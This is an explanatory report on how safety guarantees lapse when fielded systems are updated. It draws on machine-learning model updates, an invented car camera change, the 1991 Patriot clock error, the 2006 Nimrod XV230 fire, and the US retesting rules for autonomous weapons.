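# Keeping safety guarantees valid through years of updates to fielded AI systems

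## What a safety guarantee covers and how updates undo it

Aircraft, weapons, cars and medical devices stay in use for years or decades. Over that time their makers and owners replace much of their software, sensors and computers and, increasingly, their machine-learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Before such a system enters service, engineers collect evidence that it is safe enough. That evidence describes the system as tested, so after each change engineers have to work out how much of it still applies and what they need to show again. This problem is older than machine learning, and some of the best-documented cases don't involve machine learning at all.

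A safety guarantee, as used here, is a claim that one configuration, used in one operating domain, fails no more often than a stated rate. The configuration is the exact combination of software, model, settings and hardware in one unit at one time. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown the system to be safe, such as rural roads in daylight. If λ(c, D) is the failure rate of configuration c in domain D, and r is the stated rate, the guarantee is λ(c, D) ≤ r. It does not cover a new configuration c′ or a new domain D′, however small the difference looks.

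### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Engineers justify a safety guarantee with an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is an artefact such as a test result or a simulation, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

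Every case also rests on assumptions, which are conditions the engineers take as given, such as a clean lens or tyres with tread. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want developers to write these down for each learned component, including the quality of its sensors and its operating domain. A change that breaks an unwritten assumption is easy to miss because no test fails when it happens. Test scores are also only part of a typical case. According to *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating how well learned components perform, industrial practice combines numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

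*General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, separates two activities that engineers often treat as one. Verification produces evidence that the output of a development phase meets that phase's requirements. Validation confirms that the specification itself fits users' needs and the device's intended use. For example, if a specification requires brakes to react within 0.3 seconds, brakes that do so pass verification, but they fail validation if 0.3 seconds is too slow for the roads where people drive the car. A new use can therefore undo validation even when the code still meets its specification. The 2002 document still stands except for Section 6, on production equipment and quality-system software, which later FDA guidance replaced.

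### Long service lives and four sources of change

Vehicles and medical equipment stay in use much longer than a model version does. The Airbus A320 has carried passengers since 1988. The US Air Force received its last B-52 bomber in 1962 and plans to fly the type into the 2050s. The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, and hospitals commonly keep a large scanner for about ten years. The pace of model updates varies a great deal. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Fixes That Fail* that developers may update a personalisation model every few hours, which would be impractical for a large language model. Even at one release every six months, a car that lasts twelve years would run 24 versions.

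Changes made after release have caused many known software failures. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those (79 percent), the defect was introduced by a change made after the first version shipped. A regulator that reviewed only first releases would have missed most of these defects. The figures are old, and they measure a share of recalls, not the risk per update.

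Software is the most familiar source of change. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 on its way to Newark pitched down and lost height with the autopilot still engaged. No machine learning was involved. The aircraft's elevator and aileron computer, which helps move its control surfaces, ran the newest software, and Airbus identified a malfunction of that computer as a possible contributing factor. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The company's alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, traced the weakness to the combination of the ELAC B hardware unit and software version L104. Software can detect and correct bits that radiation has flipped, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club, SCSC (2026), explains in its newsletter, so two versions on the same computer may well differ in how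 they withstand radiation.

Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that some 6,000 aircraft, about 60 percent of the A320 family in service, needed a fix before flying again. Most needed only a rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier release. About 1,000 of the oldest also needed a hardware change.

Replacing one model in a system with a more accurate one can make the system perform worse. Wu and colleagues studied the kind of system a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimates depth from a pair of camera images and other models use that estimate to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth model with one that made smaller errors on its own test (1.21 against 1.28) and retrained the detectors to suit it. Car detection got worse on all four measures and pedestrian detection on three of four.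 Average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell the most; for one pedestrian detector it dropped from 38.5 to 31.5. The new depth model was more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. That alone doesn't explain the pedestrian result, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues attributed that loss to noisy distant examples in the detector's training data, and it disappeared when they trained on nearby pedestrians alone.

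Hardware changes can break behaviour in ways that a software rollback can't fix. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot with a replacement gripper, where behaviour that worked with the old gripper can stop working.

A guarantee can also fail without any update to the model, because of drift, a change over time in the data the model receives or in its performance. Drift affects even a locked model, whose parameters stay fixed in use until a new release replaces them. Learned components make errors at rates that depend on the situation, so an overall failure rate is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. For example, a hypothetical pedestrian detector might miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 500 at night. If 10 percent of its encounters happen at night, it misses 2.9 in 10,000 overall. If the car's owner then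 starts an evening delivery round and the night share rises to 30 percent, the detector misses 6.7 in 10,000, which violates a guarantee of at most 5 in 10,000 even though the software is unchanged.

Many changes look too minor to report. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists a recalibrated sensor, a different payload, a new cloud service and new users among the events after which a safety claim can lapse without any obvious failure.

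### Tracing the effects of a change

For ordinary software, engineers use change impact analysis to work out which claims, tests and components a change can affect. FDA's guidance asks for this analysis after every change, even a small one, because a local edit can have large effects elsewhere in a program. An engineer lists the altered code, follows the calls and data that lead out of it, marks each component along the way and repeats the tests that cover those components. The repeated tests are called regression tests because they are used to find regressions, which are things that worked before an update and fail after it.

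The method works because compilers and linkers identify dependencies from the source code, and engineers can record others by hand. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a scheme in which each item of evidence carries a list of what it depends on, including tools and hardware. Revising a circuit board can then void the tests of which signal runs to which pin, and changing the compiler can void the tests of the built firmware, without affecting the approval of the requirements. The assessment ends in one of four verdicts: unchanged, revalidation required, stale or unknown. Evidence can be reused only if the verdict is "unchanged" and the list of dependencies is complete.

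It is seldom possible to list everything that a change to a learned component will affect. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by Google engineers with years of experience of live systems, summarizes the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its input signals, so a shift in one can alter the importance of all the others. Changes to learning settings or data selection can have similarly wide effects. Retraining adjusts parameters that all inputs share, so it can change the output for any input, including those unrelated to the reason for the update.

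Downstream components make this worse because they adapt to a model's errors. Sculley and colleagues describe an input signal that has long been miscalibrated. The model that uses it has probably learned to compensate, so when someone corrects the signal without announcing it, the compensation becomes an error. An engineer tracing the code would miss the problem, because the interface is the same and the number it carries is more accurate. Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owner, which leaves the list of affected components incomplete from the start.

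Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*. They built simulated robot tasks from separately trained modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, then swapped single modules for retrained versions that fitted the same slot. On a task in which two arms put a peg into a hole, one version succeeded in 88 percent of its own trials and the rest in 32 percent or less. Including the good version changed the success rate of the whole task by up to 52 percentage points. Low-compute measures of how differently the versions behaved did not identify it. On an easy picking task, every version succeeded every time, so the choice of version made no difference.

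The slogan is too strong if taken literally, since one of the four pedestrian scores in the depth experiment hardly moved. A narrower, more defensible claim is that a dependency graph can identify the components at risk from a retrained model but cannot show that any of them is unharmed. Only tests can show that, and a better average score is not enough, because it can hide negative flips, which are inputs that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

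Sometimes the owner does not know there is a change to analyse. Lee and colleagues give the example of applications built on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. They contrast this with aircraft software, which they describe as frozen after certification. The contrast may be less sharp than that, since the A320's software stays frozen only until the next release.

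### An invented example: replacing a camera

One example is a car with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Its design is partly based on SMIRK, a research system for rural roads. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for that system, with evidence from simulation only. Radar finds an object on a collision course, a learned detector decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian, and if so, a braking module applies the brakes. SMIRK's developers worried about two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something else and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

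The invented assurance case has three claims. Now the supplier stops making the camera, and the car maker fits a sharper one.

| Claim | Existing evidence | After the camera change |
|---|---|---|
| Braking starts within 0.2 seconds of a detection | Bench tests of the braking module | Holds, after a check that the new camera leaves timing and power supply alone |
| The detector recognises 99% of pedestrians less than four seconds from impact | Staged crossings on a test track, seen through the old camera | Needs new tests: repeat the crossings |
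| Ghost braking happens at most once per 100,000 km | 300,000 km of ordinary driving with no such event | Nobody can judge it without new road data |

The braking claim still holds because none of its evidence involved images. The detection claim is in doubt, but the maker can settle it with track tests. The claim about ghost braking is the hardest to settle, because ghost braking comes from rare sights that nobody thinks to stage, such as a coat on a fence or a poster of a runner.

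If such events occur independently at rate r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−rd). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than r, the maker needs that chance to be at most 0.05, so rd must be about 3. At one event per 100,000 km, this means driving 300,000 km without a ghost, and one ghost raises the requirement to about 474,000 km. The count restarts at zero with the new camera. The maker could alter the old recordings to resemble the new camera's images, but the claim would then also assume that the alteration is faithful. It could also run the new camera and detector in shadow mode, where they process real traffic without controlling the brakes. This is safer than a live trial but takes just as many kilometres.

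The two image-based claims can also conflict. SMIRK guards against ghosts by rejecting images unlike its training data. Sharper images from a new camera may differ enough from that data that SMIRK starts to reject real pedestrians. Retraining the detector on new images might fix this, but the maker would then have changed the model as well as the camera, and any track tests done with the old model would no longer apply.

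### Repeat everything, repeat part, or limit change

Like everyone who maintains a fielded system (one in real use), the car maker can gather all the evidence again, gather only part of it again, or limit what may change.

Repeating every check is the easiest policy to defend, but *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) points out that many of the repeated checks waste money if an update only edits the manual or changes a part that none of them examines. For the invented car, ten test vehicles driving 500 km a day would need two months at every release to recheck the ghost-braking claim alone. Full repetition can also give wrong verdicts. Over 48 module updates, Qin and colleagues found that it agreed with their reference verdict only 75 percent of the time, partly because the test tolerated small drops that the reference counted as regressions. Running a simpler test on each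 module, and the full test only where the simpler one was inconclusive, raised agreement to 81 percent with half the testing effort. This result is encouraging for partial repetition, but it comes from one simulated task.

Renewing only part of the evidence after an update requires a judgement about how large the change is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when a change affects a robot's body, physical abilities, exposure to hazards or core behaviour. Partial renewal also requires records of which check ran against which version, because otherwise an old result can be used to support a release on which the check never ran. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, would attach a configuration, an expiry date and a list of dependencies to every piece of evidence, so that a change invalidates only some of it. Srivastava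 presents this as a proposal not yet tested in practice. Methods for updating the assurance case itself also depend on such records.

Limiting change can mean locking a model, banning certain modifications, or declining an update. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reported that bugs had led US airlines to avoid new releases of the aircraft's flight-management software. They did so as a precaution, as the Federal Aviation Administration had just concluded that the bug then in the news posed no safety hazard (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*). An operator that stays on an old release keeps the evidence gathered for that release, but also keeps its faults and gets no protection from drift.

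## Two military accidents in ageing systems: Patriot in 1991 and Nimrod in 2006

The Patriot missile battery that failed in Saudi Arabia in 1991 and the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 were both old designs that their owners had modified many times and had come to use in ways the designers never planned for. Neither used machine learning. Patriot was an automated system that tracked targets by radar and directed missiles at them. The Nimrod was a crewed patrol aircraft whose fatal fault was in its pipes.

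### The clock in the Patriot battery

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that guarded the air base there did not fire at the missile. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the office that audits US government agencies for Congress, the cause was a timing error that grew while the battery stayed switched on.

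Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next, then processed only echoes from a small area around that point, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirmed that the object was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer did not process the missile's echoes.

The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so after 100 hours it read 3,600,000. To get seconds, the computer multiplied that number by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as 1/3 has none in decimal. Its binary digits (0.000110011...) repeat forever, but the computer's registers, the small stores in which it did arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff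 Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the computer kept 23 binary places, which gives 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046. This made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds too short, which adds up to 0.34 seconds over 3.6 million ticks.

| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
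| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The figures in seconds and metres come from GAO. The percentages are scaled up from a single measurement, a 20 percent shift that Israeli crews recorded after eight hours. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which would happen after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

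Patriot's designers had little reason to worry about such long runs. They built the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles with speeds up to about Mach 2, and they expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army put the batteries in permanent positions and used them against missiles travelling at about Mach 5. The shift is proportional to both running time and target speed, and the new use increased both. After four hours, the timing error would have misplaced a Mach 2 aircraft by about 9 metres.

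### An update that corrected only part of the arithmetic

The rounding error alone does not explain why the battery lost the Scud. To track a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are too low by the same proportion, nearly all the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other.

Skeel, a computer scientist, later learned that an earlier update had upset this balance. Programmers had written Patriot's software in assembly language about twenty years before the war. They modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and at least one of these updates added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the subroutine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers inserted it in only some of them, so the computer could subtract an uncorrected time from a corrected one.

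Let t₁ and t₂ be the true times of two pulses, and let ε be 2⁻²⁰. If the computer uses the old conversion for both pulses, it calculates the interval as (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε), which is wrong by about one part in a million. If it uses the old conversion for the earlier pulse and the new one for the later pulse, it gets t₂ − t₁(1 − ε), which equals (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁. The error εt₁ grows with the time since the battery was last restarted. For example, if two pulses arrive one second apart after 100 hours, the old software would calculate an interval of 0.999999 seconds and the partly corrected software 1.3433 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in the extra third of a second.

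On Skeel's account, the update introduced the dangerous fault. The original software was inaccurate throughout but tracked well enough, and the update made tracking much worse by making only some of its numbers more accurate. Correcting the miscalibrated signal that Sculley and colleagues describe does the same kind of harm. Skeel doesn't name a source, and GAO, which checked the relevant code, blamed the loss of precision without mentioning a partial correction. But unlike GAO's account, Skeel's explains why the errors failed to cancel.

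Change impact analysis could have caught this fault, since an engineer can search a program for every place that converts the time. A short regression test probably could not. After two hours, the gate would have shifted by about 14 metres, or 5 percent, and the battery would still have tracked its targets. A tester would have had to leave the system running for most of a day to see it fail. GAO mentions an endurance test only among the measures that followed the accident. (US policy on autonomous weapons now calls for new tests after changes, but it did not exist in 1991.)

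### Two weeks from report to delivery

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack, thanks to Israeli recordings. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided against attaching portable ones because they feared an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used the recorders and shared the data. GAO gives the dates:

- **11 February:** The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received the Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours.
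- **16 February:** The office released software that compensated for the error.
- **21 February:** It sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way.
- **25 February:** The Scud hit the barracks.
- **26 February:** The corrected software reached Dhahran.

The office produced the fix in five days, but delivery took another ten because staff had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Drones that can load new models only between missions face a similar gap between release and installation.

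The message of 21 February left this gap open because it did not specify how long a "very long" run was. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. They also never used the Israeli data to work out when the system would fail, although the calculation is simple. If the gate shifts by 20 percent in 8 hours, it shifts by 50 percent in 20 hours.

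An exact instruction, such as "restart at least every eight hours", would have kept the timing error below 0.03 seconds and the shift at or below 20 percent. Restarting set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so three restarts a day would have put a battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes, or 0.3 percent of the day. Installing a new version took at least one to two hours. Dhahran's airfields and ports had six batteries, so commanders could perhaps have staggered the restarts. The message also went out at about the right time, since 100 hours before the attack was 21 February.

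Such an instruction would have let the battery track the Scud and fire, which the clock error prevented. It might not have saved the soldiers, though, because nobody can say whether the missiles would have hit. The Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 80 percent of their targets in Saudi Arabia and later lowered the figure to 70 percent. A University of Notre Dame web page quotes testimony to Congress that the true rate could be below ten percent, "perhaps even zero", and Skeel mentions similar doubts.

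### How decades of modifications led to a fire

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first Nimrod to join Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it took on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230* records that the crew received fire and smoke warnings about 90 seconds later. Six minutes after the warnings, the aircraft exploded, killing all fourteen people on board.

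The military Board of Inquiry could not visit the crash site because of fighting nearby, and most of the wreckage disappeared, so it had to rely on the flight data recorder, a damaged tape and witnesses. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to examine the wider causes. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, attributes the design flaws to three stages of work, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

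In about 1969, the Nimrod's manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another. A brief from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) explains that this cross-feed duct allowed the crew to shut engines down and restart them in flight. It passed through a "dry bay", a compartment that was supposed to stay free of fuel but was next to a fuel tank. The pipes there could be hotter than 400°C, and the bay had no fire detector or extinguishing system.

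Around 1979, British Aerospace added a supplementary conditioning pack. The upgraded Nimrod MR2 carried many more electronics, and according to On Target Aviation, its two existing air-conditioning systems could not cool them all. The new pack drew hot air through the cross-feed duct, so pipes in the bay were hot whenever the pack was running, not only when the crew restarted an engine.

Nimrods were equipped for in-flight refuelling during the Falklands War. They "had not been designed for this", according to the RAF Museum's *Air-to-air refuelling in the Falklands War*, but the ministry ordered the equipment on 13 April 1982 and the first test flight took place on 30 April. British Aerospace fitted a permanent version in about 1989. If a tank became too full during refuelling, a pressure-relief valve could release fuel outside the aircraft. The fuel could then run back along the fuselage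 and into the dry bay.

Haddon-Cave thought that this was probably what happened to XV230, and that a leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source of the fuel. But he had "no doubt" that the hot ducting in the bay lit the fuel, which probably reached it through a gap between two types of insulation.

A review of any one of these modifications alone could easily have missed the danger. The refuelling equipment was working as intended when its valve released excess fuel, and so was the conditioning pack when its pipes were hot. The hazard came from the combination, in a compartment that an engineer working on the refuelling system might never think to examine. Checking every pair of modifications quickly becomes laborious, because three modifications form 3 pairs but twenty form 190. A better method is zonal hazard analysis, in which engineers go through the aircraft one compartment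 at a time and ask how the systems in each could affect one another. AAPWG, a British military working group on ageing aircraft, advises that an aircraft will probably need such an analysis of its whole structure after modifications or long service.

However, the modifications created only part of the problem. Haddon-Cave also counted the original duct as a design flaw. Army Technology reported that George Baber, who had led the ministry's Nimrod team, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". The modifications made this existing hazard worse by keeping the pipes hot for longer and adding another way for fuel to reach them.

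The investigators also disagreed about whether the aircraft's age contributed to the loss. FlightGlobal's *Age of airframe not a factor in crash* (2007) reports that the Board of Inquiry criticised maintenance policies but found that the age of the airframe "was not a factor". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists the difficulty of maintaining an ageing aircraft among seven steps that led to the loss. Both may be right. A new aircraft with the same layout could also have burned, but a long service life gave engineers more time to add equipment and crews more time to get used to leaks.

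### Warnings that nobody followed up

In the mid-1980s, two decades before the accident, engineers noted the danger during tests of another version of the Nimrod: fuel released by the relief valve could enter compartments in the fuselage. The RAF found no evidence that anyone had investigated this further, and called the discovery "particularly disturbing".

XV230 had shown signs of trouble. Its relief valve had opened twice during the crew's three previous flights. FlightGlobal reported that people took fuel streaks on the fuselage for a normal effect of the fuel system. In November 2004, a hot-air duct had burst in another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". An incident like this is new evidence about a safety claim even if nobody has changed the aircraft, and someone has to compare it with the assumptions behind the claim.

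*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes a 1998 warning from an RAF team that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its usual level of activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Officials dismissed the findings as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then set its logistics organisation a target of cutting costs by 20 percent in about five years, while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased demand for the aircraft. It also abolished the post of RAF chief engineer.

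The ministry had planned to retire the MR2 in 2006, but its replacement was late. Haddon-Cave concluded that without that delay, XV230 would probably not have been flying that September. Extending an aircraft's life prolongs its exposure to every hazard that engineers have left unresolved, even though the extension doesn't change its configuration.

### The safety case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

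BAE Systems had to identify each hazard, judge how serious it was and show that it was under control. When it handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". One of these was the fatal hazard, H73 (the risk of fire from the cross-feed and conditioning ducts), which the engineers had identified but not properly assessed.

Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems gave the impression that its work on the safety case was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully either, and appointed a relatively junior person to manage the project. The team later classified hazard H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and judged that a careful one would have prevented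 the accident.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds because the aircraft had changed. Flights before 1979 provided no evidence about the conditioning pack, and flights before 1982 provided none about refuelling in the air. Only flights since the permanent refuelling equipment arrived in about 1989 tested something like the aircraft that burned, and the RAF began using that equipment more heavily only in the late 1990s. The invented car's ghost-braking record lost its value in the same way when the camera changed.

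In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that no flying or engineering staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped write the safety case and that very few knew it existed. These staff could have described the leaks and how often crews refuelled in flight. He also complained that safety cases for old aircraft often reconstructed decades-old design documents and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and maintenance problems. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written originally. They recommended starting from current operations and looking for the hazards that need action.

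The speech puts much of the blame on outsourcing and says the ministry outsourced the Nimrod safety case entirely to the manufacturer. The review gives a more balanced account, in which the ministry's own team decided to call H73 tolerable. Doing the work in-house therefore does not guarantee a better result. The people doing it also need enough time, knowledge and independence to question what others tell them.

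### Replies and reforms

The Ministry of Defence accepted much of the criticism. Defence Secretary Des Browne acknowledged failings when the ministry published the Board's findings in December 2007 (Ministry of Defence, *Publication of the Board of Inquiry (BOI) Report*, 2007). After Haddon-Cave's review appeared in October 2009, the ministry apologised again and said the review had identified "key areas where we have failed in our duty".

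Baber told the inquest that the team had made mistakes in its hazard assessment. In an interview for the review, Baber also described a lack of supervision and feeling "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of senior oversight. Haddon-Cave accepted that such pressures partly explained the team's failures, but not that they excused them.

Haddon-Cave accepted some criticisms of the ministry but rejected the coroner's charge that it had a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave also rejected the coroner's recommendation to ground the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete, and argued that the coroner had misunderstood the legal standard, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Haddon-Cave attributed the underlying problems to structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

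The RAF first limited how crews used the aircraft. It banned the use of the conditioning pack, which removed one source of heat, and the head of the RAF said that the Nimrod was then fit to fly. But fuel continued to escape, and after another Nimrod suffered a major leak over Afghanistan in November 2007, the RAF stopped refuelling the type in flight. Both bans reduced a known danger without waiting for a redesign, as the restart instruction that Patriot crews never received could have done.

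Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations. One was to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that engineers would look for dangers instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. He also recommended that each aircraft type have a single, concise risk case and one risk register for its whole life. The armed forces or their regulator would maintain both, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft.

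In April 2010 the ministry set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which issued its regulations in August 2011. Under the Ministry of Defence's current guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, engineers should keep the log for a system's entire life, review it regularly, and mark hazards as closed when they no longer apply, but never delete them. This matters when a later modification makes a closed hazard relevant again. Outside aviation, the guide to safety cases from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has an appendix on the review's criticisms.

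Problems with old aircraft persisted after a new regulator was set up. In November 2016 the RAF grounded its Sentry radar aircraft after an inspection found major faults in wiring and cabin conditioning. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, reported that engineers at a 2017 seminar discussed the Sentry's insulation blankets, which were still of a type that had helped spread a fatal airliner fire in 1998. It praised the work of the Sentry's new airworthiness team but questioned how much had improved since the loss of XV230.

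## The US rule on retesting autonomous weapons after a change

The US military's rule on retesting weapons after a change, which came too late for Patriot, is part of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version took effect in January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. People usually discuss the directive as a policy on human control over weapons, but it also determines which tests and approvals a weapon needs when its software, mission or surroundings change.

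Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The retesting rule covers both kinds, but not mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. It therefore probably leaves out drones that only search for mines, even if they receive new models between missions.

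### Testing after a weapon enters service

A new weapon goes through initial operational testing, in which military crews use it in realistic conditions. Section 3 of the directive applies to changes made after this testing. It gives much of the discretion to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent office for such tests.

Every later change must undergo enough testing to show that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use the best methods the department has, automate them where feasible, and look for any new operating states. An operating state is a variable, or a list of variables, that reflects the system's status. If a change creates or revises a state, the director can order tests tailored to it. A change to the state transition matrix, a table of which states the system can move between, may require a new operational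 test of the whole system.

An invented drone can illustrate these definitions. It carries a warhead, hunts for vehicles with air-defence radars, and has four states. In Locked, the warhead cannot fire. In Search, the drone flies over a set area and examines what it sees. In Attack, it dives at a target. In Abort, it locks the warhead and flies home. The matrix below has a 1 for each move between states that the drone can make and a 0 for each that its software blocks.

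| From | To Locked | To Search | To Attack | To Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Abort | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Five possible updates have different consequences:

| Update | Effect on states and matrix | Tests under Section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the flight log to save storage | None | Check the critical safety features |
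| Search from 300 metres instead of 600 | Revises Search | The same check, and tailored tests of Search |
| Resume searching after losing a target | Turns the 0 for Attack to Search into a 1 | The same check, and perhaps a test of the whole weapon |
| Land on a roof and wait with the motor off | Adds a state and the moves into and out of it | The same check, tailored tests of the new state, and perhaps a test of the whole weapon |
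| Retrain the model that recognises radar vehicles | None that the matrix shows | The same check; anything more depends on judgement |

The third update shows why changing one entry in the matrix can justify so much testing. Under the original matrix, an attack run ends in a strike or in Abort, and the drone can search again only after landing, so it makes at most one attack run per flight. After the update, it can make as many as its battery allows. Separate tests of Search and Attack might not reveal this, because the drone searches and dives exactly as before.

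Adding the waiting state also changes the matrix, because the drone needs a way to enter it. The same is true of any useful new state, so in principle each one could lead to a test of the whole weapon. The rule uses the word "may", so the test director decides whether to run that test. Real weapons also have far more states than this drone. Ten yes-or-no settings give 1,024 states and more than a million possible moves between them, so engineers have to group states and automate many of the checks.

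### When a change needs new approval

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

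Many weapons are exempt from this senior review, namely semi-autonomous weapons and those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks while an operator supervises. A Patriot battery guarding an air base under its crew's supervision would probably be exempt, though its updates would still need the tests in Section 3.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. If officials approved the invented drone for attacks on radar vehicles in the desert, a modified version would probably need a new review for use in cities or against fuel trucks. Retraining it on more desert images probably would not require one. The directive does not define "substantially", so cases in between are open to argument.

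The rule compares a changed weapon with the version that officials approved, not with the release just before the change. This is sensible because twenty small updates can add up to a large difference even if none of them looks important. The comparison works only if someone has kept a record of what the approved version could do.

An enemy's actions can also make old evidence less relevant. If the enemy starts using inflatable decoys and nobody modifies the drone, the rule on modified versions does not require a new review. A separate duty to monitor the weapon's surroundings has to cover that case.

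Commanders in the field must use a weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval. They also may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions unless senior officials approve. For example, a commander would need that approval to set a gun that defends a ship against missiles to look for targets on shore by itself.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not apply to the tests in Section 3, so a weapon rushed into service would still need testing after each change. U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, deals with reporting of these waivers.

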